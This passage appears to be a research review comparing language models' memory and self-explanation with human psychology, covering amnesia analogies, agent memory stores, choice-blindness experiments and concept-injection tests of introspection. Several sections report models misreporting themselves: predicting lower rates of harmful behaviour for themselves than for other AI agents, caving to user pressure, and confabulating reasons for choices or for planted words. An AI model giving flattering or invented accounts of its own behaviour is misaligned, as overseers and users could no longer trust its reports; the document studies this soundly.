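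Models can contradict themselves for reasons other than losing track of the secret. In another game, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. This rose to only 21% when the researchers named the object at every step, and to 27.5% when they also supplied the correct rankings of objects by weight, size and so on. The model still contradicted itself in most games when it had nothing to keep in mind, which casts doubt on their conclusion that keeping the object in mind is the main difficulty. The researchers didn't test people, who would probably make some mistakes over 250 questions too.

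Newer research has looked for active control in the activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes a set of internal patterns that a model can report, call up deliberately, hold, and use for the intermediate steps of silent reasoning. Anthropic's summary of the work gives the example of "France". Once that pattern is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using these patterns, it still chatted normally but lost its more complex abilities.

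These patterns resemble working memory more closely than the context window does, because the model can select them and use them for different purposes. They also suggest a better version of the guessing game. Researchers could ask a model to think of a number, look for it among these patterns, replace it with a different number, and see whether the model's later answers change to match. If they do, the model was holding a number it had never written down.

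### Human memory effects in models

Psychologists have catalogued many regular errors in human memory. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) tested models for seven of these effects and found five.

Both people and the models remembered less when a list was longer, and both remembered items better after repeated exposure. (Cao and colleagues call the second finding a list strength effect, although psychologists normally use that term for how strengthening some items on a list affects the others.) Both also had trouble with overlapping facts. If someone learns that the lawyer is in the park, that the lawyer is in the church and that the doctor is in the bank, the two facts about the lawyer interfere with each other. Both could apply what they had learned to new, related situations. Both also had false memories: people who hear "bed", "rest",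 "tired" and "dream" often say that they also heard "sleep", and the models likewise "remembered" related words that the researchers had never shown them.

The order of the material affected the models less than it affects people, and the models did better with random or meaningless material. Both differences make sense if the text is available in the context window. People remember the first items of a list well partly because they have had more time to rehearse them, and the last items because those are still in working memory, but a model doesn't depend on rehearsal. People also remember nonsense badly because they can't connect it to anything they know, whereas a model can copy a meaningless string from the window.

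The false memories are more puzzling for the same reason, since a person who still had the list in front of her could check it. Perhaps a list of words about sleep makes "sleep" a likely word to write, and this sometimes outweighs the information about what was on the list. Or the model may have learned how people respond in this famous experiment.

Models have learned a good deal about human memory. Ulakci had GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash rate how memorable people would find awkward sentences such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house", each following a sentence that either fitted it or didn't. The ratings tracked how well 85 people later recognised the sentences. A model could use what it has learned to imitate human forgetting without forgetting anything. To test for such imitation, researchers could write new lists in which invented words are related only by definitions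 in the prompt. Knowledge of the classic experiment would then be much less help.

Overlapping facts don't always cause trouble either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all the easily confused drug facts right, though they overlapped in much the same way as the facts about the lawyer. In people, overlap mainly slows answers, and this slowing has no clear counterpart in a model.

If models behave differently from people because they remember too much, giving them less to remember should make them behave more like people. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, using a game about brewing potions. Players chose which of six potions to make and found the recipes by trial and error. The 175 human players often tried ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen, pairing the first with the second, then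 the first with the third. A player who does this needs to remember only the last combination. People did it 13 times on average, while the averages for the five models ranged from about 0.5 to 3.6.

The models had a full record of their attempts in the context window, so they needed this strategy less. Molinaro and colleagues therefore cut the record from 188 trials to 120, 48, 24 or 12. Most models got worse at making potions but hardly changed which potions they chose to make. If anything, they tried ingredients in order less often.

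Molinaro and colleagues call this a crude approximation of human memory limits, because people don't lose everything before a certain point and keep the rest word for word. Another problem is that people know they forget. A player who tries ingredients in order is guarding against future forgetting, a habit she has practiced for years. Removing part of a model's record gives it less information but doesn't teach it that habit, though training a model with a short record from the beginning might teach it.

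### The comparison with amnesia

Psychologists divide human long-term memory into several kinds. Semantic memory is knowledge of facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Episodic memory is memory of events in one's own life, such as getting lost in Paris on a school trip. Procedural memory is memory of how to do things, such as ride a bicycle. The psychologist Endel Tulving, who introduced the distinction between episodic and semantic memory in 1972, later stressed that remembering an event involves a sense of reliving it.

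A model's weights serve as semantic memory, and to some extent as procedural memory, since they determine both what the model knows and how it writes. Nothing in them clearly corresponds to episodic memory. A model may be able to recite a poem from its training text, but it can't recall being trained on it. People also forget where they learned most of what they know, but they remember many other events.

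In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Andrej Karpathy said that language models have something like anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories. He said that a new colleague gets to know an organisation, sleeps, and gradually builds up expertise, but a model doesn't do this by itself. He compared a model's context window to working memory and mentioned the films *Memento* and *50 First Dates*, whose main characters keep forgetting recent events.

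The best-known patient with this condition was Henry Molaison, who in 1953 had an operation for epilepsy that removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. He could still hold a conversation and recall much of his youth, but he didn't recognise researchers who had worked with him for years. The comparison correctly predicts that a model can be fluent and well informed and still have no memory of helping the same user yesterday. It also predicts that a model will be out of date, and may respond as if the current year were the one in which its training text ends.

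Molaison's amnesia is a poor guide to what happens within a conversation. He lost track of new information soon after something distracted him, whereas a model can quote the first message of a long chat. In this respect, the heroine of *50 First Dates*, who remembers each day perfectly until she falls asleep, is a better match than any real patient.

The comparison also fails between conversations, because patients with amnesia still learn. Molaison practised tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, and got better over three days, although each day he thought he had never done it before. In a 2010 study, patients with damage to the hippocampus watched sad film clips and stayed sad after they had forgotten the clips. But if a user spends an afternoon teaching an assistant to format invoices, the model will be no better at it in the next chat unless the software has saved something.

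A patient also goes on living a single life, in one body and among people who remember him, while a model may be in thousands of conversations at once. Molaison could no longer add to his memories of events, but a model never had such memories.

Some rarer patients are closer to a model in this last respect. In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus had been damaged at birth or in childhood. They could hardly remember what had happened during the day, yet they had learned to read and write at ordinary schools and knew a fairly normal range of facts. Like a model after pre-training, they knew a lot without remembering the events they had learned it from, but they also kept learning, which a model in use does not do.

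### Notes, retrieval and summaries

Developers get around the lack of lasting memory mostly by saving text. By the end of 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could all draw on a user's earlier chats through saved notes about the user, searches of past conversations, or both. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides this process into forming, updating and retrieving memories.

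Suppose a user mentions in March that she is allergic to peanuts. The software, often using a language model, picks this out of the chat and saves a note. In May she says that a new test came back negative, so the software has to replace the old note or at least mark it as outdated. In June she asks for a dinner recipe. The software searches its notes for anything relevant and adds what it finds to the context window. Some systems search only at the start of a task, and others search repeatedly during it.

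Each stage can fail. Many systems search by turning notes into lists of numbers and picking those closest to the user's question. This works badly when notes are nearly identical. Zahn and Chana found that, on facts chosen to be hard to tell apart, the top result was correct only 20% of the time.

A model may also miss saved information because it doesn't search for it. Khan and Lipizzi gave agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, a limited context window and a place to save notes about a trip. The agents recalled none of five facts they needed without the notes and an average of 3.6 to 4.8 with them, depending on the model. They saved up to 17 notes but searched them only once in each run, and every fact they missed was in a note that this search hadn't returned.

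When a conversation gets too long, software often replaces the older part with a summary. Zahn and Chana had Claude summarise 2,000 facts in about 3,000 characters and then asked it about individual facts. Claude couldn't answer 60% of the questions, but it said so rather than inventing values. Heavy losses were inevitable because the summary had only about one and a half characters per fact.

In their other, more worrying experiment, they placed 20 unusual instructions in a long conversation about a project, such as never to use a certain popular piece of software, and had the model summarise the conversation repeatedly. The summaries kept 91% of the instructions after one round, 62% after two and 46% after three. The model kept working with the same confidence and broke the instructions it had lost. It can at least notice a missing fact when asked about it, but nothing prompts it to notice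 a missing instruction. Zahn and Chana are promoting their own storage system, which keeps facts outside the context window, so they had a reason to choose tests on which summaries do badly.

People also lose detail when they retell a story. But a colleague who has forgotten the reason for a rule may still feel uneasy about breaking it, while a model working from a summary has only what the summary contains.

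The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that reading a note can be a way of remembering. They imagined two people who want to visit a museum. Inga recalls the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook where he writes everything he needs to know. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because he always carries the notebook, can consult it easily, and trusts what he has written in it.

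Khan and Lipizzi turn the first two of these conditions into a requirement for speed. In their view, a store that returns results in a fraction of a millisecond can work as part of an agent's working memory, while one that takes a tenth of a second over a network is an external tool. In one test, they gave agents a fixed time each turn to check whether they had already taken an action. Agents with the fast store repeated none of 12 actions, while those with the slow one repeated 7.2 on average. But the time limit was too short for even one search of the slow store, so the result shows only that agents can't use notes they have no time to retrieve. Khan and Lipizzi accept that the agent also has to consult the store and act on what it finds.

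Otto looks up an address, which is a fact, but remembering an event is different. If a model reads the note "In March the user was upset about her exam", it learns that this happened, much as people know from their parents where they were born. It can't recall what else she said that day unless someone saved that too. Inga could probably recall details of her last museum visit that she had never thought worth noting. Reading a short note about an event is more like semantic memory than episodic memory. The model also depends on whoever wrote the note, since a false note would look the same as a true one.

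If the software loads the full transcript of a conversation into the same network, the network computes nearly the same activations as it did the first time and can continue as if no time had passed. A person who rereads an old letter doesn't return to the state of mind in which she wrote it. Rereading can therefore restore more of a model's earlier state than remembering does for a person, except for any hidden reasoning that the software has discarded. The restored activations don't show whether the model relives anything.

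### Learning after training

Saved text changes what a model reads, but it doesn't make the model better at anything the way practice improved Molaison's tracing. That would require changing the weights during use, which researchers call continual learning. Hu and colleagues include memory stored in weights in their survey, but they say that a model's weights can't be updated quickly. Developers release new versions, some of which are trained on earlier users' conversations, but this training happens in batches rather than while a model is being used.

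One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on new material alone changes its weights in ways that can damage what it learned before. Learning Spanish doesn't usually erase someone's French. An influential theory from 1995 holds that the brain avoids this problem with two systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, then replays them so that the rest of the brain can slowly learn from them and combine them with older knowledge. This would explain why Molaison kept old memories but couldn't form new ones. A saved transcript is a little like the fast system, but an assistant that only puts the transcript back in its context window has no equivalent of the slow one.

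Some newer networks have a small memory that changes as they process text. Zahn and Chana tried one such design, Titans, and report that it stored facts but failed to retrieve them on demand. They also cite their earlier work on a simpler memory of this kind, in which recall of very similar facts fell to 30–45% with only 20 facts stored and to 5–7% with 75. This interference is much more severe than Claude showed with thousands of facts in its context window, which helps to explain why developers have relied on text.

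Even if a network could learn safely from each conversation, its developer would have to choose between one set of updated weights for all users and a separate set for each, a choice that nobody faces with a human employee. With shared weights, something that Ana told the assistant in confidence could come up in Ben's chat. With separate weights, the developer would have to store and run millions of different models, and safety tests on the original would become less and less informative about any of them.

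## Explaining one's own choices

When a woman explains why she took a job, she may be introspecting, which here means reporting an internal state on the basis of that state. Listeners usually assume that she is, but she could also have worked out her reasons as a stranger would, from what she did and what she knows about people in general. The same doubt applies to a language model, which can answer "Why did you say that?" fluently whatever happened inside the network.

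### Reasons that anyone could have guessed

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people mostly explain their own behavior as a stranger would. In their best-known experiment, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly.

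The researchers found this effect by accident, while trying to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments. They guessed that people look along a row from left to right and put off choosing until they have seen most of it. They also acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their behaviour by looking for a plausible cause. A shopper may say she chose a stocking for its weave even if its position on the table influenced her, because position doesn't seem a plausible reason to like a stocking. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may only have considered why people generally enjoy parties and recalled that no one she strongly disliked was there.

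If this is right, people's explanations should be correct when the real cause is one anybody would think of, and outsiders' guesses should be just as accurate. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested both predictions. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five things: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her excellent grades, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant and said how each of these had affected their ratings. The researchers measured the actual effect of each by comparing ratings from readers with and without it. A separate group of women never saw the file and guessed how such details would affect their judgement.

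| Rating | Correlation of readers' explanations with actual effects | Correlation of readers' explanations with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Most people know that good grades suggest intelligence, and the outsiders' guesses about the intelligence rating were as accurate as the readers' explanations, with a correlation of 0.98. For the other ratings, both groups gave similar wrong answers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate explanation is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's.

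That standard is useful, but the experiment is weaker than it looks from the table. Each correlation covers only five details and uses averages across readers. If one reader knows that she is unusually hard on clumsy people, averaging hides her self-knowledge. Critics reanalysed the data in 1978 and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes.

### What people can report

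Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know much about themselves that outsiders don't, such as what they are feeling, planning or paying attention to. They denied only that people can observe the process that leads from these to a choice. An acquaintance told them he knew exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He had thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. He was probably right, but that doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname.

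More recent evidence suggests that people know more about their decisions than Nisbett and Wilson thought. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues studied choices between options with several attributes, such as flats with different rents, sizes and locations. They estimated from each person's choices how much weight she gave each attribute, and compared these estimates with the weights she reported. The average correlation between the two ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across their studies. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly identified the overall method they had used, two to three times as many as would be expected from guessing.

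A woman who says rent mattered most to her is reporting information she used, and she can do that without having observed how her mind combined rent with size. Identifying the method goes further, because it describes the process in outline. However, these were controlled tasks in which people could see which attributes might matter, whereas the stocking shoppers had no cue to consider position.

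*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a different objection, that the stocking experiment tests whether people know the causes of a decision, whereas introspection is about the decision itself. A shopper might accurately report that she chose the last pair because it felt softest, without knowing why it felt softest. This objection limits what the experiment shows about introspection. But people who ask "Why did you choose that?" often want to know the cause, and the shopper would still give them the wrong one.

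### Defending a choice one didn't make

The stocking experiment can't identify which shoppers were wrong about why they chose, because some of those who chose the rightmost pair would have chosen it anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem with a card trick. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a hidden card to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

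People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. The figure rises to at most 26% if every sign of detection is counted, including what they said in interviews afterwards. They did no better when the two faces looked very different, but somewhat better when they could take as much time as they liked.

Many participants gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Some said they had picked a woman for a feature that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. These are clear cases of confabulation, a sincere-sounding but false account of what one did or why. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, for example by praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face. Most statements were too general to assign to either face. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped and unswapped faces equally confident, detailed and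 emotional.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that the interviews ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the swaps but were too polite to object. The same group later repeated the experiment with tastes and smells, and people noticed no more than half of the swaps, even between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used a text version of the experiment. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of replies from an AI assistant and picked the better one, as paid raters do to produce post-training data. Four times, each participant was then shown the reply they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked to explain why they had picked it. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One had chosen a reply that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus over a reply that wrongly described Lucifer as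 a planet. When shown the second reply as their choice, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% probably overstates how many swaps went unnoticed. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Many participants may also have had no firm preference to remember, since their choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, not much better than chance.

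### How a model says it adds

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own arithmetic resembles the shoppers' account of the stockings. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, but it wrote that it had carried the 1. Nisbett and Wilson's standard is to compare such an explanation with an outsider's guess. Someone who saw only the problem and the answer would probably also guess that the model had carried the 1, and would also be wrong. The model's explanation contains nothing that an outsider couldn't have supplied.

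The network probably learned to explain addition separately from learning to add, as Lindsey and colleagues suggest. It would be a mistake to call its explanation a lie, because there is no evidence that the network had the correct description available and withheld it.

In other tasks too, a model can explain what it is doing better or worse than it does it. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a language model improve the settings of a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a processor. The model could see little of what determined the program's speed, and its changes worked more often than its explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. When it tuned the training of another network and could see more of what was happening, its explanations were right more often than its changes worked, by 30 points. These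 explanations were about the task, not the model's own processing. They sounded equally coherent in both settings, so a reader couldn't have used their coherence to tell whether the model would succeed.

Instead of asking a model to explain its choices, researchers can try to translate its activations into English. Anthropic built the natural language autoencoder to do this, using two modified copies of a model. One copy turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both are trained to make the rebuilt activation close to the original. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can be good enough to rebuild the activation without being true, much as a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat without describing it.

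Their objection shows that the descriptions need independent checks, and Anthropic ran some. When a description indicated that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit", the researchers changed the word to "mouse" and pushed the activations in the corresponding direction. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time. This supports the claim that the activations carried the planned rhyme, but every other description would need its own test.

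### Telling a model that it chose the other one

Wu also tried to mislead fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, about their own choices. Each model chose which of two replies was better and gave its reasons. In the next message, Wu calmly told the model that it had preferred the other reply and asked what made that one stronger. In a separate condition, Wu stated the model's choice correctly but pressed it to change its mind.

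Nine models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. Models gave in far more often under pressure, at a median rate of 91.4% across the thirteen models with a clean version of that test.

A model that gives in to pressure may still be able to identify which reply it originally chose. As in other cases of sycophancy, it changes its answer without necessarily misreporting the old one. Accepting a false claim about which reply it chose is closer to what happened with the photographs. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 rejected 99 of 100 such claims, but in the remaining case it reversed its reasons. It had called Response A unhelpful and repetitive. After being falsely told that it had chosen A, it wrote that A was focused and clear and that B introduced a confusing tangent.

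Wu then repeated the test, keeping the model's choice in the conversation but removing its reasons. DeepSeek-R1 now accepted the false attribution 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models, though Wu's summary of the study describes a general surge to over 50%. Six other models still rejected nearly every false attribution, and acceptance fell in one model.

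Wu concludes that models notice the error by matching text rather than by monitoring themselves. That seems right for the models that needed their written reasons to notice it, and the others could have reread the two replies and judged them again. But checking the record is a sensible way to find out what one chose. Wu's human participants couldn't do this, because the page didn't show which reply they had clicked or put the two side by side. The results therefore don't show that models know their own choices better than people do. A fairer comparison would let people look back at their original answer and reasons before responding.

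### Words the model didn't write

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, altered models' answers as the models wrote them. Nineteen open-weight models answered simple factual questions, and whenever a model produced the word "the", software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "canoe". The model then had to continue from the altered text. Cetoli used 100 questions and 101 replacements, and three of the nineteen models classified all the replies by majority vote.

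Depending on the model, 62% to 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or stuck on the odd word, although some of these still contained the correct answer. Between 1% and 46% remarked that a word was out of place. Fewer than one in a thousand stated that a word had been substituted, and some of those gave the wrong location for it.

When the models did offer an explanation, it was usually a more ordinary one. Qwen2.5-72B's answer that a week has seven days was followed by the word "Rowboat". The model then wrote that it had meant to say "That's all!" and apologised for its mistake. Gemma 3 27B claimed it had added an odd word to be playful, and Qwen2.5-14B suggested that the user had made a typo. Cetoli gives these as examples and doesn't report how often models apologised.

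A person who found "rowboat" in the middle of her own email would also suspect a slip, or perhaps her phone's autocorrect. In human writing, people nearly always wrote the words in their own messages, so an apology is a likely continuation. The models also had trouble describing the problem because the software kept replacing "the" in their comments. Qwen2.5-32B wrote that "Lantern is replaced with lantern", probably because it couldn't write "the".

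Cetoli argues that every model registered the interference internally, even if its reply didn't mention it. The evidence is a rise in surprisal, which is −ln p for a token the model gave probability p. Over the eight tokens after a replacement, average surprisal was 0.06 to 0.54 higher than in an untouched answer, making a typical token 6% to 42% less probable. But a strange word makes the text after it harder to predict in anyone's writing. To show that a model registers interference with its own words, we would need a larger rise than the same odd words cause in someone else's text.

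The network has information that could reveal the swap, because its activations favoured "the" just before each replacement and later tokens can draw on those activations. These models almost never used that information to give a correct explanation. They were fairly small, with at most about 72 billion parameters, and some ran in compressed form, so larger models might do better.

### Stable descriptions of the wrong model

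People also ask models about their general habits, such as whether they would lie under pressure. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' answers to such questions with how the models behaved. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine sets of tasks covering sycophancy, discrimination, lying and other behaviour. For example, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when a user objected, then asked the model to predict those rates.

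To check whether the predictions drew on any self-knowledge, they also asked each model about capable AI agents in general, and used other models' self-descriptions as predictions of its behaviour. The table shows how well each kind of answer correlated with the tested model's behaviour.

| Source of the prediction | From a description of the situation | With the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
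| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The bottom row has an advantage because averaging several models' answers cancels out some of their errors. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also compared individual models. When a model had seen the exact questions, its answers about itself correlated with its own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25.

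Nisbett and Wilson's account predicts this result for people, though here other AI models took the place of the outsiders. The one consistent effect of naming the model was to make the answers more flattering. For descriptions of harmful behaviour, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

The models described themselves similarly when the researchers repeated the questions, but consistent answers can still be wrong, just as a bathroom scale can always show five kilos too little. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pushback, in any subject, although its actual rate varied between subjects. Asking it again would only confirm that this is its usual answer. If the answer comes from general knowledge about AI assistants, each repetition draws on that same knowledge and not on the model's behaviour. Stability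 is worth checking, because an answer that changed at random every time couldn't be accurate, but researchers also have to compare the answer with what the model does.

On some tasks, the models were too similar for self-knowledge to help much. All of them found much the same exam subjects difficult, so a good general theory would predict any model's results. The discrimination test is more informative because the models differed more, but asking a model about itself and asking it about AI agents in general gave the same correlation, 0.26. Models also varied a lot on long tasks with tools, but they saw only how each task began, so they may have predicted poorly because the rest was hard to forecast.

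A person predicting whether she would back down in an argument can recall arguments she has had, but a model normally can't consult its earlier conversations. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models some of this missing history, as records of their measured behaviour on other parts of the same test, the correlation rose to 0.19. An outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same records, so the models had no advantage in interpreting their own.

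### Where the explanations come from

A person's theories about why people act are at least about creatures like her. Such theories misled the readers of the job application about what influenced their liking and sympathy for the applicant, but worked well for their judgments of intelligence. A model's general knowledge comes largely from human writing, so a model should explain itself worst where its methods differ most from human ones, as they do in arithmetic. On questions about how AI assistants behave, models can draw on writing about AI instead, which may be why their predictions had any success. One could test this by asking a model how a schoolchild, another language model and the model itself would each add 36 and 59. If it describes carrying the 1 in all three cases, its account of itself adds nothing to its general knowledge.

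A network may still be able to report its own states directly. Experimenters can test whether it has access to them that an outsider lacks by inserting a concept into its activations and asking whether it detects the concept. The explanations discussed here don't need such access, and most would probably sound the same without it.

The other main difference is what remains of the original choice. Someone handed the wrong photograph has only a memory of the face she preferred, and the photograph can override it. A model's earlier answer stays in the context window word for word, so the model can usually correct a user who misquotes it. But the context window holds only what the model wrote, and its written reasons can omit what determined the answer, as they did when models followed planted hints without mentioning them. Rereading those reasons won't reveal what was left out.

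Researchers could reproduce the card trick more closely by letting a model choose between two replies, secretly rewriting its answer to name the other one, and then asking for its reasons. Gemma 3 12B usually changed a planted answer when the task was to pick an even number, where the error was easy to detect. If two replies are equally good, there is no error to detect, so models would probably defend the planted choice much more often, as people did with the faces.

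## Detecting one's own internal states

A hungry person can usually tell that she is hungry without looking in a mirror. Other people have to judge from her face, her words or a measurement of her body. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access, or having information about one's own states that an outside observer lacks. Most explanations that models give for their choices don't require privileged access, so researchers have looked for it by changing a model's activations directly.

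### What counts as introspection

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a lightweight definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software draws each token. The temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the report, so the report meets both conditions.

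Siyuan Song, Harvey Lederman and colleagues objected that anyone who read the sentence could have done the same. When they asked a model for a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they also found that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models'. Song and colleagues would count a self-report as introspective only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could produce with the same amount of computation.

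Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria:

1. Accuracy: the description is true of the internal state.
2. Grounding: the description depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because developers trained it to say so is accurate, but its description isn't grounded.
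3. Internality: the state affects the description inside the network, and not through text that the model has already written.
4. Metacognitive representation: the network represents the fact that it is in this state, before or while it reports it.

The temperature report doesn't meet the internality requirement, because the temperature affects the report only through the written sentence. The requirement for a metacognitive representation is harder to apply. Suppose researchers stimulate a network so that it is likely to write "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It begins "I am thinking about", as almost any reply would, and the next word is "love". The answer is accurate and has an internal cause, but until that word the network may have had nothing that represented its own state. Lindsey didn't find such representations directly, but he looked for indirect evidence by asking the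 model whether it detected anything unusual, since a tendency to write "love" doesn't by itself produce the answer "yes".

### How people might know their own minds

Philosophers disagree about whether people meet a standard like this. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes the main positions. Suppose Maria says that she believes the museum is closed on Mondays. According to David Armstrong and William Lycan, she has an inner sense that scans her mental states, somewhat as her eyes scan a room. According to David Rosenthal, she has a higher-order thought, a thought about her belief. Peter Carruthers holds that she interprets herself by the same kind of reasoning she would use on a friend, for example by noticing that she has just planned a visit for Tuesday. Alex Byrne holds that she asks herself whether the museum is closed on Mondays and, if the answer is yes,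 says that she believes it, without considering her mind at all.

Lindsey's requirement for a metacognitive representation is close to Rosenthal's view. A model can easily follow Byrne's procedure, because it only has to work out whether the Earth is round to say whether it believes that the Earth is round. Carruthers's account fits the way models explain their choices by drawing on general knowledge. Singh and colleagues criticize only the claim that models can inspect their own activations, and accept that a model could more easily satisfy the inferential account.

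If Carruthers is right, a definition of introspection that requires an inner sense would exclude people's knowledge of their own beliefs. In that case, a model's failure to meet the definition wouldn't distinguish it from humans.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's method, concept injection, is a form of steering in which the experimenter knows what the correct report would be. The first step is to find a pattern of activations for a concept such as bread:

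v(bread) = activations for "Tell me about bread" − average activations for the same request about other words

The second step is to add this pattern to the activations h at one layer, multiplied by a strength α, while the text stays the same:

h′ = h + α × v(bread)

Researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before the question and continued through the reply. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. Without this last condition, a model could have written "bread" and then inferred from its own text that something was wrong.

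Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. Anthropic's other released models succeeded less often, and none of the released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, repeated the experiment with open models, including several versions of Google's Gemma 3 27B.

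| Model | Reports an injection | Also names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | at least 20% | about 20% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, base model | about 40% | | 42.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, after post-training | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same, with refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The base model said yes about four times in ten whether or not there was an injection, so its answers gave no information about whether there was one. Lindsey likewise found that Anthropic's base models were no more likely to report an injection when there was one.

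To test whether an injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the usual answer is no. The number of yes answers didn't rise. Injecting "bread" might also make the model likely to write about bread, and "Yes, I detect a thought" might be the easiest way to begin. But when the prompt invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, Opus 4.1 still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials.

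The explanation in the prompt made a large difference. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, the model answered yes 42% of the time with an injection and 20% without one. Only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the concept itself. Even successful replies may include invented details. One reply to an injection of "constellations" described Orion appearing vividly, but the experiment did not test whether that detail corresponded to anything in the network.

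Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one in which people defended photographs they hadn't chosen. The model read a sentence and was asked what word came to mind, but Lindsey filled in its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. If Lindsey had also injected "bread" while the model read the sentence, it more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. Injecting "bread" after the answer didn't have this effect.

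The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. Lindsey interprets this as the model checking what it had intended to say. But the injection may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, and then a model that only checked whether "bread" fitted the sentence would also accept the word. The model could still copy out the sentence correctly, so it hadn't misread the words, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation.

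### Detecting a change without knowing what changed

A model may detect that a concept has been injected without detecting which concept it is. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that models named the concept far less often when the injection stopped before the reply began. Lederman and Mahowald, who wrote the paper, argue that models name the right concept only because the injection makes them talk about it. Macar and colleagues found that detecting an injection and naming the concept depend mostly on different parts of the network.

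Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a person detects a real signal and then makes up a story about its content. For example, someone can correctly report feeling uneasy but blame the coffee when the cause was an argument that morning.

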